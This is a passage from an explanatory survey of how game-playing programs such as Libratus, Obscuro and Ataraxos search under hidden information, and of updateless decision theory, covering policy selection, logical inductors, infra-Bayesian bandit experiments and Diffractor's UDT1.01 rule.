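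Moravčík and colleagues also tested how well a simple adaptive opponent could exploit DeepStack. The opponent is given the tested program's probabilities for every act and chooses its replies as if nobody will bet again. It won more than 3 big blinds per game from each of several programs that relied on simplified games, over four times what it would win if they folded every hand. It lost more than 0.35 big blinds per game against DeepStack. The test gives only a lower limit on exploitability, so a more sophisticated opponent might still find weaknesses.

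### Libratus

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus, a program that relies more on its blueprint. The blueprint distinguishes every hand in the first two betting rounds, and Libratus generally follows it in those rounds. For the last round, the blueprint sorts 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. Libratus uses this coarse part only to estimate the opponent's values. From the third round on, it re-solves the subgame without grouping any hands, and repeats this after each bet by the opponent.

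Re-solving also helps when the opponent bets an amount missing from the blueprint. Earlier programs rounded such a bet to the nearest size they had prepared for. In a small test game with one bet size missing, rounding left a program exploitable for 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Re-solving with the actual bet reduced this to 119 with a reach method and 148 with an unsafe one. Each night during its main match, Libratus also computed responses to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most and added them to the blueprint.

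The match took place over 20 days in January 2017. Four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em (Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou) played 120,000 hands and shared a prize pool of $200,000, most of it divided according to their results. Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand and beat each of them. This was a harder test than DeepStack's, because the professionals who faced DeepStack did not specialise in this form of poker.

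Libratus did better with re-solving against Baby Tartanian8, the leading program of 2016. When it followed only its blueprint, Libratus lost an average of 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With full re-solving, it won an average of 63, with a margin of error of 28.

### Games with too many possibilities

*Student of Games* (2021) applies continual re-solving to games with and without hidden information, using the same two lists as DeepStack. These methods must consider every situation consistent with the players' shared knowledge. A poker player has at most 1,326 possible hands, so two players have about 1.6 million combinations of hands, but some other games have far more hidden information.

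In fog-of-war chess, each player sees only the squares that her own pieces occupy or can move to. She often has to consider a million possible positions, as well as what her opponent thinks is possible, what he thinks she thinks is possible, and so on. This reasoning can connect 10^18 positions, some of them only through nine levels.

In *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), Zhang and Sandholm proposed following this chain for only a few levels. Their method, knowledge-limited subgame solving, drops a position if the program knows that the opponent knows that the program has ruled it out. Among the remaining positions, it keeps the program's own policy fixed in situations the program knows it is not in. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), Zhang and Sandholm also optimised the policy in those situations. Neither version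 is always safe, because a dropped position may affect the best policy.

Their program, Obscuro, has no blueprint. It stores every position consistent with its observations, samples at most a few hundred of them, and builds a subgame from the sample and its earlier calculations. It improves its policy with a variant of CFR while extending the tree, and uses Stockfish, a program for ordinary chess, to evaluate the positions at the edge of the tree. Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength. In August 2024 it beat the top-ranked player 16–4 in a 20-game match, although the player had a night to study the first ten games. In a separate test of 1,000 games, the full program scored 58 percent against a version that kept its policy fixed in situations ruled out by its observations.

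### Updating one decision at a time

Stratego hides much more information than fog-of-war chess. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats search during play as intractable. It describes DeepNash, a neural network that was trained by playing itself and chooses moves without search. A trained network is also a whole policy, since it gives an act for any history, but nobody has to write out the histories. DeepNash reached the level of human experts but did not surpass the best players.

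*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023), by Sokota and colleagues, describes a search method that replaces solving a subgame with one further step of the kind of learning that produced the program's policy, applied only at the current decision. The program does not need to list everything the players might jointly consider possible. The method outperformed earlier search methods in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, and reduced approximate exploitability in two small competitive games.

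*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that uses this approach and cost less than $8,000 to train. Before each move, a second network generates likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos plays out its possible moves against these arrangements, looking 40 moves ahead, and shifts probability towards the moves that do well. A penalty keeps the new policy close to the trained one.

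Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4.

Like unsafe re-solving, this search assumes that the opponent has been following a known policy, in this case the program's own. The penalty limits the damage if the assumption is wrong. The trained network scored 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it on the Elo scale, where a higher rating means stronger play. Without the penalty, the rating with search fell to 1,733, far below that of the network alone. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits peculiarities of its own network that other opponents do not share.

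The same method improved play in Hanabi, where a player who changes her policy during the game could confuse her partners. Average scores rose with each additional player who used search.

Superhuman play may not require search in some games with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play a real-time strategy game through self-play, with rewards based only on wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

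## How long to think before fixing a policy

Poker programs do some of their calculation before play, to produce a blueprint, and some during play, by re-solving. An updateless agent also has to decide how much to calculate before it settles on a policy. This is difficult because an agent learns by calculating. Working out a digit of pi gives it information, just as looking at a coin does. If it must choose its policy before learning anything, it must apparently choose before calculating anything, and then it cannot tell which policy is best.

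### Observations missing from the table

Diffractor calls an observation plannable if the agent's policy specifies in advance how to react to it. The histories in a policy's lookup table consist of plannable observations. An unplanned observation is any other information that affects what the agent does. Most unplanned observations are results of the agent's own calculations, such as its estimate of an act's expected utility or of how an act in one branch affects another.

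The agent could add these results to the table, but that would make it much larger. Suppose the agent completes one yes-or-no calculation before each act in the five-step problem. The number of histories rises from 31 to 682 (2 + 8 + 32 + 128 + 512), and the number of policies rises from about two billion to about 2 × 10^205. If each calculation instead gives an estimate with a thousand possible values, there are about 1.6 × 10^16 histories.

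The larger table also creates new unplanned observations, because the agent has to calculate how good each way of filling it in would be. For example, it might need to calculate how an act taken after estimating its benefit at 0.03 affects the branch where the estimate was −0.02. The table doesn't include the results of these calculations either, and adding them would require more calculations.

### What updating gains

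Let x be a fact the agent is unsure of, y an act, and f(x, y) the resulting utility. Then

max_y E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max_y f(x, y)]

The left side is the value of choosing one act before learning x, and the right side is the value of choosing after learning x. Suppose an agent can bet that a certain digit of pi is even, winning $10 if the digit is even and losing $6 if it is odd. If the agent considers both equally likely, betting is worth $2 and declining is worth nothing, so the left side is $2. If the agent computes the digit first, it bets only when the digit is even, so the right side is ½ × $10 + ½ × $0 = $5.

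A lookup table can gain as much. The table "bet if even, decline if odd" is also worth $5, and in general the best table g satisfies

max_g E[f(x, g(x))] = E[max_y f(x, y)]

This holds if the probabilities and payoffs in each case do not depend on what the table prescribes for other cases. If they do, a table can be better than updating. In counterfactual mugging, for example, a table earns $45 and updating earns nothing. But to find a good table, the agent has to know f and how the environment responds to g, which may take a lot of calculation or experience. Diffractor concludes that agents will have to "update towards a good way to be updateless".

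### Beliefs about mathematics

Most theories of rational choice leave this problem out. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that these theories assume logical omniscience, meaning that the agent can carry out every relevant computation. An agent without this ability has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of computations it has not finished.

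A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. *Logical Induction* treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount. For a distant digit of pi that no efficient method can predict, the inductor learns to give each of the ten values a probability of about 10 percent. If it runs long enough to compute the digit, it becomes nearly certain of the answer.

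A Bayesian agent that has learned too much can go back to its prior and use it to choose a policy. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that a logical inductor has no such prior. The post illustrates why one is needed with an example in which an agent knows a random bit and a predictor doesn't. The agent takes either $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, it also gets a large reward, say $100, as long as the predictor expects that it would have taken $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take $5 on 0 and $10 on 1, which is worth ½ × $5 + ½ × $110 = $57.50. An agent that decides after learning the bit always takes $10, so it never gets the reward.

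The post compares this to keeping secrets. People may decline to answer a question even when they have nothing to hide, so that their silence reveals nothing when they do have something to hide.

### Policy selection

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes that the agent choose a policy using early beliefs and carry it out using later ones. Suppose it has time to run a logical inductor for n steps. It picks a much smaller number, f(n), and proceeds as follows:

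1. Run the inductor for f(n) steps.
2. Use the resulting beliefs to estimate the expected utility of each policy in a limited set. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an act.
3. Choose the best policy, apart from occasional experiments with others.
4. Run the inductor up to step n, give its beliefs to the chosen program, and take the act that the program returns.

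A short program can specify how the agent uses the results of its calculations, so the agent does not need a table with a row for every possible result. One such program is "take the act that is best according to the later beliefs", so the agent can choose to be updateful where that seems best. The set of policies grows with n, but slowly enough for the early estimates to remain accurate.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

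Suppose Omega runs a counterfactual mugging using the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. Omega asks the agent for $10 if the digit is odd, and gives it $100 if the digit is even and the agent would have paid had it been odd. After f(n) steps the agent still considers odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, and the agent chooses it. If the agent later computes the digit and finds that it is odd, it still pays.

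If f(n) is too large, the agent computes the digit before choosing. When it assigns probability p to "odd", paying is worth $100 − $110p, so it refuses once p exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. If f(n) is too small, the inductor's beliefs are still close to arbitrary. The inductor might assign 95 percent probability to "odd" for no good reason, causing the agent to refuse, or it might misjudge what the policies do.

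Demski shows that the agent learns to pay if computing the digit takes more than f(n) steps. With a slower-growing f, this result also covers digits that are easier to compute, but the agent takes longer to reach sensible policies. He offers no rule for choosing f and calls the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight".

Computing the digit early may not be a mistake. According to *Doubts about Updatelessness*, an agent that knows the digit can adopt a policy of paying when it is even and refusing when it is odd. The policy of paying costs the agent nothing when the digit is even, because Omega will never really ask. If odd and even digits are equally common, this earns an average of $50, compared with $45 from always paying.

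But this works only if Omega leaves the agent's own calculation alone when it imagines a different digit. If Omega also changes the result of that calculation, the imagined agent believes the digit is odd and refuses, so the real agent gets nothing. No one has settled what the rest of mathematics would be like if a digit of pi were different, so the outcome depends on how Omega makes its prediction. The post concludes that the problem is unfair because it rewards agents for the details of how they think.

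The same post gives a clearer case in which looking first helps. A mugging depends on a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega gives the agent $2 if the agent would have paid on 0. The agent can first look at a clue that matches the bit 75 percent of the time. Always paying earns 50 cents on average. Paying only if the clue is 1 earns 62.5 cents, provided Omega keeps the clue the same when imagining the other bit. If Omega always imagines a clue of 0 instead, that policy loses 12.5 cents on average.

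The agent should therefore learn everything that the predictor holds fixed, and then choose a policy for the rest. This follows from the inequality above, with policies in place of acts. To apply this argument, however, the agent has to know what the predictor holds fixed.

### A predictor the agent can simulate

Thinking for too long also hurts the agent in Newcomb's problem if it has more computing power than the predictor. In one version, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing. The agent can simulate the predictor and find out what is in the opaque box. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes earns $1 more, so it takes both. Even a weak predictor can learn that such an agent always takes both, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

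Policy selection avoids this if f(n) is small enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice of policy. The agent's early beliefs then imply that the predictor will fill the box if the agent's policy is to take only that box, so the agent chooses that policy and gets $10. It can still simulate the predictor afterwards, but its policy is to ignore the result. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the chance of one-boxing is at least 95 percent, the agent can take both boxes almost 5 percent of the time and average nearly $10.05.

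An agent can also learn too early that it exists. In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it infers that it exists before choosing its policy, it no longer has a reason to plant them.

No choice of f helps with the Troll Bridge problem, in which a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its occasional experiments. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the bridge would explode. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore make that conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem this is enough for the agent to prove it. Demski argues that the agent eventually finds this proof however slowly f grows, and then stops crossing except in experiments. One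 commenter doubted that the proof works.

The agent also cannot use its later beliefs to reconsider the chosen policy unless the policy allows for that. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) argue that nobody can feasibly build powerful agents by choosing every part of a policy in one big computation, because agents have to do new work when they face a new situation. They prove that a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its payoffs depend only on how it effectively behaves. But they find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its decisions at once never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

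### The trade-off between learning and commitment

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that no stopping point can be right in general. If an agent lets its acts depend on a fact, it can use that fact wherever it helps, but its selves in the branches where the fact is true and where it is false may then work against each other. Ignoring the fact keeps those selves coordinated but loses the benefit of knowing it. This tradeoff applies to every fact the agent could learn, including mathematical ones.

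Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use. If the procedure for deciding depends on all the facts, the agent has already given up its commitment, and if the procedure doesn't depend on them, the agent is being updateless. An agent that knew exactly where each fact would help and where it would hurt could plan for both, but agents rarely know this in advance.

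A commenter on Demski's post suggested adding a stage in which the agent uses still earlier beliefs to decide how its early beliefs should determine the policy. Soto answered that extra stages protect better against learning too much, but make more of the outcome depend on beliefs based on very little knowledge.

Committing early can be disastrous when two agents both do it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose that if only one swerves, she loses 1 and the other gains 1, and if they crash, each loses 10. A driver who waits will swerve and lose 1 if she sees that the other has committed to going straight. If she is 90 percent sure that the other will swerve if she commits, committing has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is better than losing 1. If both drivers reason this way, they crash. Thinking longer about the other driver might correct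 the mistake, but each has a reason not to, because what she learns might persuade her to swerve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier work on decision theory prompted Dai's, objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the trade-off is about whether the agent's later acts should depend on what it learns. The agent has to settle that question using its prior, and agents with different priors may settle it in incompatible ways.

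Another commenter proposed updating on computations but not on observations. The agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and its table would not have to include the results of its calculations. It would lose money when Omega uses a digit of pi, but the commenter expected such cases to be rare. Soto questioned whether there is a sharp line between the two kinds of information, and noted that other agents might not observe it. The commenter saw no difficulty for an agent with a defined prior and observation channel. Another drawback of the proposal is that an agent that updates on its simulation of a predictor will still take both boxes.

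Other participants thought it should be possible to design an agent that is never harmed by information, since it can always do what it would have done without the information. Soto replied that guaranteeing this for every possible prior requires complete updatelessness, which makes the agent depend entirely on its initial beliefs. He accepted that the problem may be solvable for particular priors, including those that real-world agents are likely to have. His argument rules out a universal stopping rule, but an agent that knows something about its environment may still find a good one.

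### Choosing again at every step

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent that ranks policies by their worst-case value. At every step, the agent chooses a policy from its list, draws an act from that policy, and updates its beliefs, rather than fixing its policy after a short period of thought.

Its update rule keeps the expected payoff of any branch that an observation rules out, which ordinary conditioning would discard, by adding it to a running total called the offset. In counterfactual mugging after tails, a policy of paying would be worth ½ × (−$10) from the remaining branch plus an offset of ½ × $100, or $45 as before. Refusing would still be worth nothing, so the agent could update on tails and still pay, as long as any later rescaling treated both policies alike. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses the underlying theory to describe counterfactual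 mugging, XOR blackmail and versions of Newcomb's problem as tasks that an agent faces repeatedly.

Aryal and colleagues found that the agent solved Newcomb's problem and chose the best policy in a coordination game and in Death in Damascus, where a predictor tries to anticipate which of two places the agent will go. Some of these games require a randomised policy. On ordinary two-armed bandits, where the agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of reward, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses.

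In another bandit, each arm's chance of giving a reward could change at every step, between 30 and 70 percent for one arm and between 40 and 80 percent for the other. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4.

The most informative test was a bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other did so with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the arm with the 0.7 probability also had a chance of giving a reward of -1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worse case. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy for someone who knew which world they were in.

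| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior when most worlds were risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, which was 99 times that of the Bayesian agent. Choosing the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4 per round, so this regret is equivalent to 99 such choices.

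The agent's beliefs take little memory to store, because it needs only the extreme points of its set of hypotheses and updating never adds new ones. Evaluating policies is more demanding, since at every step the agent must calculate the value of each listed policy under each of these points.

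## UDT1.01: an updateless rule that chooses one action at a time

An agent that picks one act at a time doesn't need a list of policies. UDT1.0 works this way, but it can miss the best policy when acts at different histories have to be coordinated. Diffractor's *UDT1.01* also picks one act at a time, but looks for a policy that is good enough. Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the sequence stops after the fifth. The published posts describe the parts of the algorithm and what Diffractor believes it achieves, but don't include the full formula or the proof.

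### Effects that add up

Choosing acts separately is easiest when the effect of each one does not depend on the others. Suppose there are two acts and two observations, each numbered 0 and 1, and let π(g) be the probability that the agent's policy gives to act 1 at history g. An environment is locally affine if, for every history h, the probability that observation 1 comes next is

c(h) + Σ_g m(g, h) · π(g)

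Here c(h) is the probability if the agent always takes act 0, and m(g, h) is how much the probability changes if it takes act 1 at g instead. This change doesn't depend on what the agent does at other histories. "Affine" means linear apart from a constant.

Counterfactual mugging fits the definition. After heads, the probability of receiving $100 equals the probability that the agent would pay after tails, so the constant is 0 and m is 1. The environment that rewards only one exact policy, π*, does not fit, because changing an act makes a difference only if every other act already matches π*.

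Describing a locally affine environment takes one constant for each history and one number for each pair of histories, instead of one number for each combination of a history and a policy.

| Steps | Histories | Numbers needed if the whole policy matters | Numbers needed if locally affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 896 | 56 |
| 5 | 31 | 6.7 × 10^10 | 992 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9.2 × 10^310 | 1,047,552 |

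With |A| acts, |O| observations and n steps, Diffractor estimates the size at about |A| · |O|^(2n+1). This is still exponential in n, but no longer double-exponential.

An agent can also approximate other environments this way. It starts from the policy it expects to follow and works out how a small change in each act's probability would change the probability of each observation. Like a tangent to a curve, the approximation is accurate near the starting policy but may be misleading far from it, where it may give probabilities below 0 or above 1. Diffractor calls an environment "strong locally affine" if the formula gives a valid probability for every policy.

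### Influence measures

The influence of g on h is the absolute value of m(g, h). An influence of 0.03 means that switching acts at g changes the probability of the next observation after h by three percentage points. The influence measure of h lists every history's influence on h.

Influence measures help show when an agent can safely focus on its own branch. Let μ(h) be the probability of reaching h under the policy the agent expects to follow, and let utilities lie between 0 and 1. An act at g can change expected utility by at most μ(g) through later events in its own branch. It can change it by at most roughly μ(h) times the influence of g on h through events that follow h.

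Diffractor's rule of thumb compares the probability of g with its influence on the first observation, since μ is 1 at the start. If g has a probability of 0.001 and an influence of 0.0001, the agent should mostly try to make its own branch go well. If the influence is 0.01, it should usually do what its early self would want. A full comparison would also add up the influences on all other histories, weighted by their probabilities.

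The rule compares only the largest possible effects, so it can fail to account for the size of the payoffs. In counterfactual mugging, the tails history has a probability of 1/2. Its influence on what follows heads is 1, or 1/2 when weighted by the probability of heads. The comparison is a tie, but the agent should pay because $100 is more than $10.

In a strong locally affine environment, the influences on any one history add up to at most 1. The formula gives the highest probability when the agent takes act 1 wherever m is positive and act 0 everywhere else, and the lowest when the agent does the opposite. The difference between these two probabilities is the sum of the influences, and two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

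This limits how often early commitments can bind the agent. Suppose the agent defers to its first self at every history whose influence on the start exceeds that history's probability. The expected number of such histories it reaches is the sum of their probabilities, which is less than the sum of their influences. The agent therefore defers less than once on average.

This limit rules out some threats that would otherwise trap an updateless agent. In the ten-step environment that rewards only π*, an agent following π* would lose everything by changing any of its 1,023 acts, so the total influence on the start is 1,023. Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward people for how they would behave on Earth, could stay within the limit if the reward depended only slightly on each act. If the observations on Earth are equally likely and the lizards care equally about all 1,023 histories, each history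 has an influence of at most 1/1,023, which is less than the probability of even the least likely history, 1/512. The agent can then focus on its own branch at every history, unless much more is at stake with the lizards than on Earth.

The limit applies only on average. If both observations are equally likely, a history of k ones in a row has probability 2^−k. An influence of 2^−k on each such history would equal its probability for every k, yet these influences would sum to only 1. Early commitments might therefore never stop affecting an agent that kept seeing ones.

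Diffractor also suggests a different condition for agents that run forever. Along each infinite history, the ratio of influence to probability should average to zero. Total influence can then be infinite, but the agent defers to any given early self in a shrinking fraction of its decisions.

### The Surprise Game

Local affineness does not guarantee that separate choices are optimal. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting gives a reward of 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals p, the probability that the agent fights.

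Each probability here is affine in p. The agent fights with probability p, and a fight succeeds with probability 1 − p. But the expected utility multiplies them:

U(p) = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The slope is 0.5 − 2p, so the best policy is to fight with probability 1/4, which is worth 9/16. Never fighting is worth 1/2, and always fighting is worth 0. As in the absent-minded driver's problem, the squared term appears because the same part of the policy affects the payoff twice, once when the agent acts and once when the monster prepares.

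The slope has two parts. If the monster's preparations stayed the same, fighting slightly more often would raise expected utility by (1 − p) − 0.5 per unit of probability. But the monster also prepares more often, which lowers expected utility by p per unit, because preparation matters only when the agent fights. An agent that ignored the extra preparation would stop at p = 1/2, where its expected utility is 0.5, the same as if it never fought.

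UDT1.1 would search for the global maximum, however many histories were involved. Diffractor settles for climbing to a good local one.

### Playing the favoured act outright

Diffractor proposes a cruder rule than gradient ascent. It calculates the slope only once per decision:

1. Estimate how likely the agent is to take each act at each history.
2. Work out how taking each available act slightly more often would change overall expected utility.
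3. Take the act with the largest gain.

In the Surprise Game, the agent's estimate of p determines what it does.

| Estimate of p | Gain from fighting more, monster unchanged | Effect of the monster preparing more | Total | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | Fight |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.30 | Fight |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | Either |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.30 | Play safe |
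| 1 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 | Play safe |

The rule never randomises, yet it can produce the right frequency of fighting. An agent that confidently estimates p at 0.1 will fight every time, and one that estimates it at 0.4 will never fight, so both estimates are wrong. Traders in a logical inductor could profit from either error, so Diffractor expects the estimate to stay near 1/4 and fall below it about a quarter of the time, which is when the agent would fight.

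This works only if the monster cannot predict the individual decisions. A monster that could run the same calculation would prepare exactly when the agent was going to fight. The agent would then lose every fight and average 3/4 × 0.5 = 0.375, less than it would get by always playing safe.

The rule can also settle on a poor policy. In the coin problem, where the agent's answers on heads and tails must match, let a and b be the probabilities of naming $20 after heads and after tails. The expected payoff is 20ab + 10(1 − a)(1 − b), and its slope with respect to a is 30b − 10. An agent that thinks it would name $20 after tails less than a third of the time will therefore name $10 after heads. If it has the same expectation about heads, it will also name $10 after tails, so its expectations come true and it collects $10 instead of $20.

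The numbered copies can also fail to coordinate. If both expect each copy to say A 60 percent of the time, the rule makes both say B, and they win nothing. They succeed if both expect copy 1 to say A more than half the time and copy 2 to say A less than half the time, because copy 1 then says A and copy 2 says B.

Diffractor hopes that such traps will be rare in practice because a policy has so many parts that can change. He also points out that gradient methods train neural networks well even though they aren't guaranteed to find the best network. The experiments on forgetful agents give this hope some support, since regret matching+, another local method, often found the global optimum.

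### Choosing a way of thinking

These calculations assume that the agent knows how its actions affect other branches. In reality, it has to estimate these effects, and its estimates change as it thinks. The new estimates are observations that the policy didn't include, so it doesn't specify how to respond to them.

Diffractor therefore applied the gradient idea to decision rules instead of acts. At each history, the agent has beliefs about expected utilities, influences and its own policy. A decision rule takes those beliefs and returns an act. A metapolicy gives each history a probability distribution over decision rules. Diffractor then asked which rule the agent should use slightly more often at a given history.

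Under some strong assumptions, adding a little more of UDT1.01 does at least as well as adding a little more of any other rule, whatever the metapolicy and history. Diffractor compares this to discovering that the best small change to any meal is to replace some of it with salt, which would make a block of salt the best meal. By the same reasoning, no metapolicy does better than always using UDT1.01.

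The rival rules include ones under which the agent ignores its new beliefs and takes an act fixed in advance. So, if the assumptions hold, an agent using UDT1.01 has no reason to wish it had committed earlier and stopped thinking. But each comparison holds the rest of the metapolicy fixed, so the comparisons do not show that an agent using UDT1.01 everywhere will find the best policy. The agent may still settle for $10 in the coin problem.

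### Four kinds of effect

UDT1.01 is a version of the gradient rule. It adds up four terms for each act and chooses the act with the highest total. It differs from a simple gradient calculation because the terms use the agent's beliefs at different times.

| Term | What it measures | Beliefs used |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Effects on the agent's future | The agent's present beliefs |
| Retrocausal | Effects on events in its past, through predictions of this act | Those of the past self whose next observation the act affects |
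| Acausal | Effects on branches it is not in | Those of the latest past self that did not know which branch would occur |
| Correction | Benefits of early commitment that a past self expected its later self to overlook | Those of that past self |

Parfit's Hitchhiker is an example of a retrocausal effect. A driver rescues an agent stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the agent will pay $10,000 on reaching town. In town, the agent knows it has been rescued, so its present beliefs give it no reason to pay. The retrocausal term instead uses the beliefs the agent held in the desert, when the rescue was still uncertain.

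Counterfactual mugging is an example of an acausal effect. If the mugging depends on a digit of pi, an agent that has computed the digit still weights the reward in the other branch by the probability it assigned to that branch before the computation.

Diffractor considers several other selves whose beliefs the agent could use, and rejects them all:

- The beliefs of a self in another branch may not be well defined, since nothing settles what the agent would believe if pi had different digits. That self also has no power to bind the agent, because it is not in the agent's past.
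- The beliefs of a future self are not yet available.
- A more recent past self already knows how the event turned out, and so sees no reason to care about influencing it.
- An even earlier self would have preferred to wait and let a better-informed self make the commitment.

Other considerations can outweigh these past beliefs. If an early self expected a promise to be worth keeping even if it meant losing one life, and the agent later finds that keeping it would mean losing the whole world, the causal term can outweigh the others. The agent may also find a way to keep the promise with little sacrifice and still achieve the larger aim.

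A variant of counterfactual mugging by Demski and colleagues shows why the choice of past self matters. Omega tosses a biased coin, and every possible bias is equally likely. The agent sees some demonstration tosses before the final one. If the final toss lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, Omega may pay the agent $100, depending on what the agent would have done on tails.

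If Omega keeps the demonstrations fixed when it imagines tails, the agent should pay only if the probability of tails, given the demonstrations, is below 10/11. That probability is exactly 10/11 after nine tails in a row and 11/12 after ten, so the agent should refuse. If instead the chance of getting the $100 depends on how often the agent would pay across all the demonstrations it might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which ones it has seen.

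The beliefs in the table give the same answers. When the demonstrations are fixed, the latest self that did not yet know the result of the final toss had already seen them. In the other version, paying also helps in branches with different demonstrations, and the latest self that did not yet know which demonstrations would occur had not seen any.

According to Demski and colleagues, an updateless agent behaves as if it had updated when an act in one branch has a negligible effect on both the expected utility of the other branches and the probability of each branch. Diffractor's acausal and retrocausal terms measure these effects.

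A past self can track how later acts affect its own expected utility without knowing exactly which branches benefit. For example, it may have learned that refusing to reveal secrets tends to help, without being able to say in which branches. If it tracks only these overall effects, the number of estimates falls from about |A| · |O|^(2n) to about |A| · |O|^n, or from about two million to about two thousand for ten steps with two acts and two observations. Grouping similar situations could make the number polynomial, but Diffractor has no principled way to group them.

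### When to leave a decision for later

The algorithm relies on the general argument for updating, that an agent can choose better once it knows more.

The weak point is the assumption that choosing act A now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to A if it waits. Diffractor identifies two cases in which this assumption fails.

One is an opponent that can see a commitment but cannot predict what the agent will decide later. Suppose a trader will lend the agent goods worth $100 only if the agent has already committed to paying back $30. Committing now is worth $70. If the agent waits, the trader lends nothing, so a later decision to pay is worth nothing at best.

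The other case is a later self whose estimates are predictably wrong. An early self that foresees this has a reason to choose the act in advance. UDT1.01's correction term is meant to account for both cases, but it depends on the early self's ability to judge how its later self will go wrong.

Demski and colleagues need similar assumptions to show that a UDT1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One of their proofs assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each act the policy prescribes, considered separately, also looks at least as good as the agent's own act. This assumption fails in the coin problem for an agent that always names $10. They concede that the proof relies too heavily on this assumption.

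In another of their proofs, the agent reasons about its future choices without knowing what they will be. It knows only that it will follow UDT1.0, and it must expect the act it will choose to be worth at least as much as the best act it can evaluate now. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof covers only modifications that change one act at one observation, and it still assumes that acts at different observations do not need special coordination.

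### Early beliefs about distant questions

For UDT1.01 to work, a past self must have sensible beliefs about a huge number of situations it never considered. An ordinary logical inductor cannot supply these beliefs. After n days, it has prices for only about polynomially many statements, and all the prices depend on each other. But there are exponentially many questions about how an act at some history would affect present utility.

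*UDT1.01* therefore proposes that the agent store a way of answering questions instead of a list of answers. A later self could ask its early self a question and give it extra time to think, in proportion to the question's length. That would not be enough time to compute a distant digit of pi.

An agent with such a system would pay in a mugging based on the trillionth digit but not the third, because its early self already knew the third. It would also refuse if the mugging depended on whether 206,892,346 is even. Omega would create a loophole by spending months stating the digit's position as "one plus one plus one", because the agent could compute the digit in that time.

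One commenter thought that it matters whether the agent trusts Omega not to have computed the digit beforehand and believes Omega would have paid, but that the amount of computation is irrelevant.

To make the answers computable, Diffractor pictures a hotel with infinitely many floors, where statements of length k are on floor k. Traders carry money upstairs and bet on statements as they go. Their bets on each floor can depend only on prices from that floor or below, on the same day or earlier, so any price can be found by solving a finite number of finite problems. Each trader has a separate budget for each floor, so it cannot overspend.

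This arrangement creates three new problems:

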